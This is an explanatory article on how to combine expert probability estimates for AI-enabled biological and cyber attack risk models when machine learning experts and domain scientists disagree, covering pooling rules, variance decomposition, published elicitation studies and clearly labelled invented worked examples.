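# Combining AI Risk Estimates When Experts Divide by Discipline

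## The problem, the terms and a running example

Quantitative AI risk models estimate how likely people are to cause serious harm with the help of AI systems, for example through a biological or cyber attack, and how large the harm would be. Records can supply few of the probabilities these models need, so modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Some of the experts work in machine learning and know how AI systems function and how fast they improve. Others are domain scientists, meaning experts in the field where the harm would occur (here biology, biosecurity or offensive cybersecurity). A disciplinary split occurs when estimates differ more between the two disciplines than within them. The modeller then has to decide whether and how to combine the estimates.

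### Why the models need experts' probabilities

A risk model of this kind breaks a scenario into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one procedure for doing this and tests it on cyber attacks. The modeller chooses an actor, a target and a type of attack, then lists the quantities that determine the risk: how many actors might try, how often each would try in a year, how likely each necessary step is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Each quantity is called a node. The modeller gives every node two values, one for attackers who make little or no use of AI (the baseline) and one for attackers with an AI system of a given ability. The difference is the uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, reach or number that comes from using AI.

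Data could in principle fill the nodes, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found gaps in what both historical records and experiments can supply. Cyber attacks do leave records, such as breach reports and databases of software vulnerabilities, but the databases typically omit any part that AI played. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. An expert therefore has to judge how an attacker would fare in an attempt that nobody has made. Elicitation can sharpen such judgements and attach ranges to them, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

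A high score on a benchmark, a standard test set for AI systems, shows that a capability exists. But how often somebody will misuse it, and with what result, also depends on the attackers and the defences they meet, which is why Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess for the node, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, the experts may revise them, and the organisers combine the second-round answers into one figure. This can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. A disciplinary split causes trouble when the organisers combine the answers.

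### One question, two kinds of knowledge

A typical question in Murray and colleagues' cyber work is roughly this: if a given benchmark task is the hardest coding task an AI model can solve, how likely is a crime group with full access to that model to develop a certain type of malware? To answer, an expert has to infer what else the model could do, which requires knowledge of machine learning. The expert must also judge which existing defences attackers could overcome with those abilities, which requires experience in security.

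A forecast for the coming year also depends on what AI systems will be able to do by then, and that changes quickly. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a test network where a model must complete a simulated 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, each made ten attempts and completed none. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed two of ten and Claude Mythos Preview six of ten. A security specialist who last followed the field in February would have had an outdated picture by May. But Anterola and colleagues point out that these results don't directly estimate how often real criminals would succeed. A machine learning expert who treated them as such an estimate would make the opposite mistake of reading too much into them.

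The two kinds of knowledge are further apart in biology. An attacker needs information, which a language model can supply, but must also do physical work that takes hands-on skill, and AI has so far helped less with that. Anterola and colleagues argue that automation is lowering this barrier. They want panels to include biosecurity specialists who can estimate real-world uplift from benchmark results, weapons experts who can judge whether a threat is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers work.

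One person could have all of this knowledge, and Murray and colleagues look for experts who know both AI and the risk domain. They expect to find fewer of them for biology than for cybersecurity. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that domain experts are scarce and that those who also understand AI development are even rarer, but they thought meaningful estimates require people who know both. A panel that cannot find such people has to combine AI experts with experts in the risk domain.

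A formula by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), which Murray and colleagues quote, shows where the halves meet:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Whether the capability exists is mostly a machine learning question. Misuse and harm depend on people, institutions and physical obstacles, which domain scientists know more about. An expert who estimates the whole product has to judge at least one factor outside their own field.

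### Probabilities, odds and pooling rules

Odds express a probability in another form, as the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not.

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 3% means odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Some rules for combining estimates use the logarithm of the odds, called the log odds. Equal ratios of odds are equal distances on this scale, so the step from 50% to 3% is about as long as the step from 3% to 0.1%, even though the first covers 47 percentage points and the second only 2.9.

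A pooling rule combines the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ given by $n$ experts into a single probability. In the formulas below, each expert $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1.

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i$$

The logarithmic pool is a weighted average of the experts' log odds, converted back to a probability:

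$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If the event is yes-or-no and the experts are weighted equally, the combined odds are the geometric mean of their odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents the rule in this form.

The median is the middle estimate once the estimates stand in order of size, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$. With an even number of experts it is the midpoint of the middle two:

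$$p_{\text{median}} = \begin{cases} p_{((n+1)/2)} & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}\right) & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

It takes no account of how far away the outlying estimates lie, only of which side they are on.

The linear and logarithmic pools give similar results for middling probabilities. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 with equal weights and get 0.55 from the linear pool and 0.57 from the logarithmic pool. The results differ much more when an estimate is close to zero, as estimates of catastrophes are. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the reports are 0.1% and 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, while the linear pool, here a plain average, gives about 25%.

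According to Tammet and colleagues, the right rule depends on what the reports represent. Averaging gives the correct probability when only one of several accounts applies and each account is weighted by the chance that it is the one that applies. The logarithmic pool is exact under other conditions, such as when both reports repeat the same evidence. When experts hold independent pieces of evidence, the right rule multiplies their odds, after correcting for the starting probability they share. The result can lie outside the range of the individual reports, which cannot happen with averaging, the logarithmic pool or the median.

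### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Twelve experts, nine from machine learning and three domain scientists, estimate the annual probability of a large AI-enabled attack. Each expert gives a probability for each of two nodes. The first is that the necessary AI capability exists, and the second is that the harm occurs given the capability.

| Discipline | Experts | Capability exists | Harm given the capability | Annual probability of the attack |
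|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experts | 9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Domain scientists | 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The last column follows from the law of total probability. With $C$ for the capability and $H$ for the harm,

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C).$$

The example assumes that the harm cannot occur without the capability, so the second term is zero. Each expert's probability of harm is then the product of their two figures, which is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for a machine learning expert and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for a domain scientist. The node for harm given the capability covers both misuse and its success, which the formula of Wisakanto and colleagues treats separately.

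The machine learning experts' final probability is thirty times the domain scientists'. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of six for the capability and a factor of five for the harm given the capability, so they disagree about each other's subject as well as their own. An organiser who asked the twelve experts only for the final probability would see 3% and 0.1% and could not tell how much of the gap came from each estimate.

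The example is simpler than a real elicitation. Its experts give single numbers instead of ranges, and those in the same discipline agree exactly, though on real panels, experts also disagree with colleagues in their own field.

### Why a thirtyfold gap matters

If the annual probability stayed the same for ten years, 3% a year would give about a 26% chance of at least one attack, and 0.1% a year would give about 1%. Whether that difference changes what anyone does depends on how much risk is acceptable.

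Some industries state such limits as numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which refer to what a model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which limit the level of risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make this distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and observe that companies had set only capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still describes these as the usual practice.

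Several researchers want numerical limits for AI as well. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers commit to a maximum annual probability for a stated harm, for example a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance. Anterola and colleagues do not offer a working numerical trigger for biological risk, because the elicited estimates it would need do not yet exist.

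Suppose a regulator sets the limit for the risk of the attack in the invented example at 1% a year. The machine learning experts' figure is three times the limit, so the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the system back. The domain scientists' figure is a tenth of the limit, so the release could go ahead. The disagreement would not affect the decision if the limit were 10%, which is above both figures, or 0.01%, which is below both. At 1%, the decision depends on how the estimates are combined, because the pooled figure can fall on either side of the limit depending on the rule and the weights.

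### Four positions

The simplest response to the split is per-head weighting, which gives each expert the same weight, so the larger discipline counts for more. In discipline-level weighting, the modeller first sets a weight for each discipline and then divides it among that discipline's experts, so a field's influence no longer depends on how many of its experts were invited. A third approach treats the split as model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which account of how the harm arises is correct, rather than about a number within one account. The modeller can also give the decision maker both estimates, 3% and 0.1%, with the reasoning behind each, instead of pooling them.

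## How far real estimates divide by discipline

All four positions assume that machine learning experts and domain scientists give different probabilities for AI-enabled attacks. No study has come to light in which researchers asked both groups the same question about such attacks and compared the answers. The closest evidence comes from panels in which several professions were asked about AI in general, and from panels in which one kind of expert was asked about catastrophes. This evidence gives little support for a wide, stable gap between fields, but it doesn't rule one out for AI-enabled attacks.

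### How to measure a split

A difference between two groups' averages is not enough to show a disciplinary split, because experts within each discipline may differ just as much. The law of total variance separates the two kinds of difference. If $Y$ is an expert's estimate and $G$ is the expert's discipline, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid G]\big)}_{\text{between disciplines}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)\big]}_{\text{within disciplines}}$$

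Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be split into two parts. The between-discipline part measures how far the disciplines' means lie from the overall mean, and the within-discipline part measures how far experts lie from their own discipline's mean. The between-group share is the between-discipline part divided by the total variance. When it is above one half, estimates differ more between disciplines than within them. For two groups of equal size and spread, the share is above one half when their means are more than two within-group standard deviations apart.

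In the invented twelve-expert example, the share is 100% because everyone agrees exactly with their colleagues. In a smaller invented example that is closer to real panels, three machine learning experts and three domain scientists each estimate an annual probability. The table gives their estimates as base-10 logarithms (log10), so −1 means 10%, −2 means 1% and −3 means 0.1%.

| Discipline | Estimates in log10 units | As probabilities | Mean in log10 units |
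|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experts | −1, −1.5, −2 | 10%, 3.2%, 1% | −1.5 |
| Domain scientists | −2.5, −3, −3.5 | 0.32%, 0.1%, 0.03% | −3 |

The overall mean is −2.25, and each discipline's mean lies 0.75 away from it. Over six experts, the squared distances between disciplines add up to 6 × 0.75² = 3.375. Within each discipline they add up to 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² = 0.5, which makes 1 for both. The between-group share is therefore

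$$\frac{3.375}{3.375 + 1} \approx 77\%$$

With only six experts, even a split that looks this clear could be due to chance. A permutation test checks how easily that could happen by keeping the six estimates and reassigning the discipline labels in every possible way. Of the 20 ways to assign three experts to each discipline, only the actual division and its mirror image give a gap between the means as large as the actual one. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05 but is the lowest the test can produce with three experts on each side. With four on each side, there are 70 divisions and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. Random labels would also give an average between-group share of 20% in a panel of six, so 20%, rather than zero, is the right comparison for the 77%.

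The share also depends on the scale. It falls from 77% on logarithms to 41.5% on the raw probabilities, because the single estimate of 10% outweighs all the others. Logarithms make more sense when the ratio between small probabilities matters. The test assumes that the experts answered independently, so if they discuss their estimates as a group, the test should use the estimates from before the discussion.

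### Four groups of AI experts

The largest comparison between professions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, who answer five or six forecasting questions about AI roughly every month. Members of the public also take part, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

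*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, in which the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. For questions on which the experts gave ranges, the researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

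That 51% is disagreement between individuals, and their fields explained very little of it. Differences between the four groups were small. The organisers compared the groups in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. With about 70 or more people in each group, a gap of two standard deviations would have been hard to miss.

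This result counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are enthusiastic. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because none of the four groups consists of biologists or security specialists, and the questions concerned AI's progress, adoption and effects on society. Groups that agree on how many working hours AI will assist can still disagree on whether it will help someone start an epidemic.

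The panel forecast major risks in its ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For 2030, the median expert's estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The institute's summary reports the experts as a single group, so it doesn't show whether the fields agree about AI's potential harm as they do about its progress.

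### Biologists and biosecurity experts on epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then estimated the probability again, assuming that large language models had reached certain capabilities.

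The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models had already done this, though most participants had not expected it before 2030. Several other capabilities led to similar increases.

The estimates for safeguards assumed instead that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These experts therefore thought that AI could make the risk several times higher and that the two safeguards could remove most of the increase.

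The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. The superforecasters' estimates of the risk were similar to the experts'. The study had no machine learning group, so it does not directly measure any gap between machine learning experts and domain scientists.

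In a smaller comparison, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a model from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In the model, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, given certain assumptions about what AI enables people with science degrees to do. The two groups' medians were again similar. This agreement suggests that the figures don't depend on training in biology, but it is weak evidence of this if the superforecasters took their estimates from the biosecurity literature.

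### A panel of AI risk specialists

A panel on the AI side gave much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 types of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

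On average, the panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The average fell to 12% when the panel assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more if existing practices continued.

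The two studies measured different things, so comparing 21% with 1.5%, or even 0.3%, does not show that AI experts are far more alarmed than biologists.

| | Williams and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Harm from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks with more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
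| Period | One year (2028) | Five years (late 2025 to late 2030) |
| Experts | Biologists and biosecurity specialists | AI risk specialists who rated only the risks they knew about |
| Summary figure | Median | Mean |
| Estimate | 0.3%, or 1.5% given certain AI capabilities | 21%, or 12% with pragmatic measures |

Part of the gap comes from the difference in period. If the annual risk stayed constant, 21% over five years would be about 4.6% a year, which is about three times 1.5% rather than fourteen times.

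The events are harder to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for deaths ten times higher, which should make their figure lower. But their category also includes autonomous, chemical and nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack could qualify by causing financial losses, even if it killed no one. An expert who thought an AI-assisted epidemic very unlikely could still have given a high figure. Using means widens the gap further, because a few very high estimates can pull a mean far above the median.

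Recruitment may matter as much. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people they found through a database and referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, they needed experience or publications in AI research, governance or risk. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

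Comparing Saeri and colleagues' panel with LEAP's suggests how much a study's design can affect estimates, even when both panels consist of AI experts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher figure, 21% by 2030, even though it covered a single category of risk and had a far higher threshold for deaths. Some of the excess may come from counting intangible harms, or losses that build up over five years instead of in one event. The rest would have to come from who took part and how the researchers asked. A modeller who took each discipline's estimates from a different study could easily mistake such effects for a disciplinary split.

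### Which side is higher

In the running example the machine learning experts give the higher figures, but in a real panel the domain scientists might. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), written partly by machine learning researchers, reviews the evidence that language models and AI-based biological tools increase biological risk. It describes the existing studies as early, often speculative and limited in their methods, and concludes that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk. The review was published before models matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, and it gives no probability to compare with 1.5%. Still, if a panel combined researchers who had these doubts with the biosecurity experts whom Williams and colleagues consulted, the biosecurity experts might well give the higher estimates.

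Machine learning experts also disagree widely among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the survey it reports, many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may raise concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read them. Either way, an organiser who recruits at a safety workshop will get a different "machine learning view" from one who recruits at a general conference. These opinions concern existential catastrophe, not attacks, but a panel on attacks would have the same recruitment problem.

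Domain scientists also differ among themselves. Biosecurity experts disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill still holds attackers back once AI can supply the information, and a median of 1.5% does not show how widely their answers vary. Some of the experts whom Williams and colleagues recruited knew biosecurity policy but not laboratory work, and others the reverse. A modeller could find a split within "biology" before comparing that group with machine learning experts.

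In cybersecurity, the available elicitations can't show a split between disciplines because the organisers looked for people who knew both fields. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they invited twenty experts in the overlap of AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The organisers excluded two experts' responses after confirming in discussions that those experts had misunderstood the question.

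*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study of a ransomware scenario in which experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One likely reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI assistance was only a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. If a panel has three people from a discipline, one such answer could create an apparent split between disciplines or hide a real one, so the organiser needs to check how each expert interpreted the question before measuring the split.

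### Finding where experts disagree

Even a well-measured split in the final probability doesn't show what the experts disagree about. It can help to ask them conditional questions, about what would follow if a certain development had already happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to study a disagreement that resembles the one about attacks, over whether AI will transform the economy. People could disagree about that because they have different views of AI or different views of economics.

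The final sample included 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", who were policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. They then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario.

The economists and AI experts held similar views on AI progress. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 7% to 20% probability, and the middle half of the AI experts gave it 5% to 20%. Their overall forecasts for annual US growth in the late 2040s were also close, with medians of 2.5% for the economists and 3.0% for the AI experts. But when both groups assumed the rapid scenario, the economists' median was 3.5% and the AI experts' was 5.3%. The overall forecasts alone would not have shown most of that difference.

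Karger and colleagues also divided up the variance in the economists' forecasts. For growth in the years to 2030, the shares were as follows.

| Source of variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What will happen within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Most of the variance came from the economists' own uncertainty. They disagreed with each other almost entirely about what would happen within a scenario. Cunningham (2025) had earlier concluded the opposite, that the dispute was about AI and not economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios combined several abilities, such as coding and robotics, so two economists who both assumed "rapid progress" may have pictured different systems. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI, though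 the researchers thought this effect was small, based on the participants' written reasons.

This result might not carry over to attacks. The economists disagreed about how likely the scenarios were, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability between about 17% and 60%. This disagreement had little effect on the variance because their growth forecasts for the scenarios overlapped so much. If an attack is impossible without a certain AI capability, as the running example assumes, disagreement about whether that capability exists matters far more.

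The method does carry over. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the thirtyfold gap combines a sixfold gap over the capability with a fivefold gap over harm given the capability. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

$$\log_{10} 30 = \log_{10} 6 + \log_{10} 5 \approx 0.78 + 0.70 = 1.48$$

About 53% of the disagreement is therefore about whether the capability exists, and 47% is about what attackers would achieve with it. If a test convinced all twelve experts that the capability exists, without changing their estimates of harm given the capability, the machine learning experts' probability would rise to 5% and the domain scientists' to 1%. The gap would shrink from a factor of thirty to a factor of five. The remaining disagreement would be about attackers and defences, and further tests of the AI system's capability could not settle it.

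## Counting every expert equally

Under per-head weighting, each member of the hypothetical panel of nine machine learning experts and three domain scientists gets one twelfth of the total weight, so the machine learning experts together get three quarters.

### The case for equal weights

Weighting every expert equally is transparent, because anyone who has the list of estimates can recompute the pooled figure. The organiser also doesn't have to argue that a virologist's opinion on AI-enabled attacks is worth more or less than an engineer's. No track record could settle that argument for attacks that have never happened.

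Equal weighting also leaves the organiser little room to steer the result once the answers are in. Someone who can set the weights after seeing 3% and 0.1% can produce any figure in between. Equal weights remove that freedom, as long as the organiser has also chosen the pooling rule in advance and said when an expert's answers will be left out, since leaving someone out amounts to giving them a weight of zero. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* had a good reason for its two exclusions, but an organiser who wanted a lower figure could look harder for misreadings among the experts with high estimates.

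Equal weights have also been hard to beat on accuracy. In a 1999 review of methods for combining experts' probability distributions, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler concluded that simple averages tend to perform well. More complex rules sometimes did better, but they were more fragile and sometimes did badly.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two experts make independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, so the first is the more accurate. If the first expert has weight $w$, the variance of the pooled error is

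$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 2$$

Suppose one expert's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 2. The best weights are two thirds for the more accurate expert and one third for the other, which give the combined estimate a variance of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, only slightly worse, but reversing the best weights by mistake gives 1. Unequal weights therefore reduce the variance on average only if the modeller picks the more accurate expert more than three times in four, which is hard without outcomes to learn from. The calculation assumes independent errors, and experts from the same discipline may share theirs.

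### How SaferAI combines its experts

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, gives every expert equal weight in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The study models nine attack scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, in which a small criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. For the other eight, a language model playing five cybersecurity experts made the estimates.

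The ransomware model calculates the expected damage per year as

$$R = N \times A \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful attack, and each $p$ is the probability that one step succeeds if the step before it has succeeded. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, and a simulation then combined their answers.

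1. Each expert worked alone on ten nodes at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 questions. The hardest benchmark task that the AI system could solve defined each level. SaferAI left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts gave their reasons as well as their estimates.
2. After an online workshop led by superforecasters, each expert worked alone again on a second, final set of estimates.
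3. SaferAI fitted a distribution to each expert's answer for each node. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities it used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$, a highest value $b$ and a mean of $(a+4m+b)/6$.
4. A computer picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal chances, and drew a value for every node from that person's distributions. It used these values to calculate the damage, then picked an expert again, and repeated this many times.

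If $f_i$ is the distribution of damage that follows from expert $i$'s answers, the result is

$$f(R) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} f_i(R)$$

This is a linear pool with equal weights, applied to whole distributions instead of single probabilities. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so the method preserves any tendency for experts who are pessimistic about one node to be pessimistic about others.

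As the benchmark tasks became harder, the experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The pooled distribution of total damage had a long upper tail, and its mean lay above the middle half of the draws. Experts with the same chance of being drawn can therefore still differ in how much they influence the mean, because a few very high draws can outweigh many moderate ones.

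SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence when they disagreed with the others.

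Part of the disagreement was about machine learning. One of the most disputed estimates was the probability that the attackers would get money from the victim, because the experts were unsure whether an AI system that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument in the workshop was that models' abilities used to improve together, when they were trained mostly on large amounts of text, but that this link has weakened as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Machine learning experts might have helped answer that question.

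All nine participants were cybersecurity experts, so the study can't show whether experts divide by discipline. Equal weights are easier to defend in such a panel because nobody has to decide how much weight to give one field relative to another.

### The invented panel under equal weights

The table shows the effect of per-head weighting on the running example, whose figures are all invented. In the second row, the panel has three machine learning experts and nine domain scientists, but each discipline's estimates are unchanged.

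| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 machine learning experts, 3 domain scientists | 2.3% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 machine learning experts, 9 domain scientists | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.1% |

For the original panel, the linear pool is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.03 + 3 \times 0.001}{12} = 0.02275$$

For the logarithmic pool, the log odds are about −3.48 for a probability of 3% and −6.91 for 0.1%, which gives

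$$\frac{9 \times (-3.48) + 3 \times (-6.91)}{12} \approx -4.33$$

Converted back, this is a probability of about 1.3%. The median is the midpoint of the sixth and seventh estimates, which are both 3%.

Under a hypothetical limit of 1% a year, the regulator would block the release with the first panel and allow it with the second, whichever of the three rules it used, although no expert has changed their estimate. For panels in between, the decision depends on the rule. With the linear pool, the pooled figure exceeds 1% if at least four of the twelve experts are from machine learning. The threshold is six with the median and nine with the logarithmic pool.

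The linear pool depends mostly on whichever discipline gives the higher estimates. In the original panel, the machine learning experts' estimates make up 99% of the sum used to calculate the average. Even when only three of the twelve experts are from machine learning, their estimates make up 91%. The domain scientists can dilute the average, but giving even lower estimates would barely reduce it further. If they had answered zero instead of 0.1%, the original panel's average of 2.3% would hardly have changed.

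The rules also differ in how much one person can move the result. If one of the nine machine learning experts had said 30% instead of 3%, the linear pool would have risen to 4.5% and the logarithmic pool to 1.6%. If one of the three domain scientists had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would have stayed at 2.3%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen to 0.4%. The median would have stayed at 3% in both cases, but the regulator can't learn anything about the domain scientists' view from it.

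### Averaging whole experts or single nodes

The 2.3% comes from calculating each expert's final probability and then averaging the twelve results. An organiser could also average each node first and then multiply the averages. The average probability that the capability exists is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.1}{12} = 0.475$$

and the average probability of harm given the capability is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.01}{12} = 0.04$$

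The product is 0.019, or 1.9%. The two methods use the same estimates and the same equal weights, but they differ by the covariance between the nodes, which measures how far experts who give a high figure for one node also give a high figure for the other. If $X$ is an expert's estimate for the capability and $Y$ is the same expert's estimate for harm given the capability, then

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

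With two disciplines whose members agree exactly, the covariance is the product of the disciplines' shares of the panel and the gaps between their estimates:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = 0.75 \times 0.25 \times (0.6-0.1) \times (0.05-0.01) = 0.00375$$

Adding this covariance to 0.019 gives 0.02275, the figure from averaging whole experts. The covariance is the same for the reversed panel but matters more there, raising the result from 0.45% to 0.83%. If the discipline that gave the higher figure for the capability had given the lower one for the harm, the covariance would be negative and averaging whole experts would give the lower result.

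Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example in which two experts both consider two events independent. One expert gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Their probabilities that both events happen are therefore 0.25 and 0.48, which average 0.365. The average probabilities of the single events are 0.65 and 0.55, and their product is 0.3575, so the events are not independent in the pooled distribution. Pennock and Wellman prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no way of combining beliefs can preserve every independence structure on which the experts agree.

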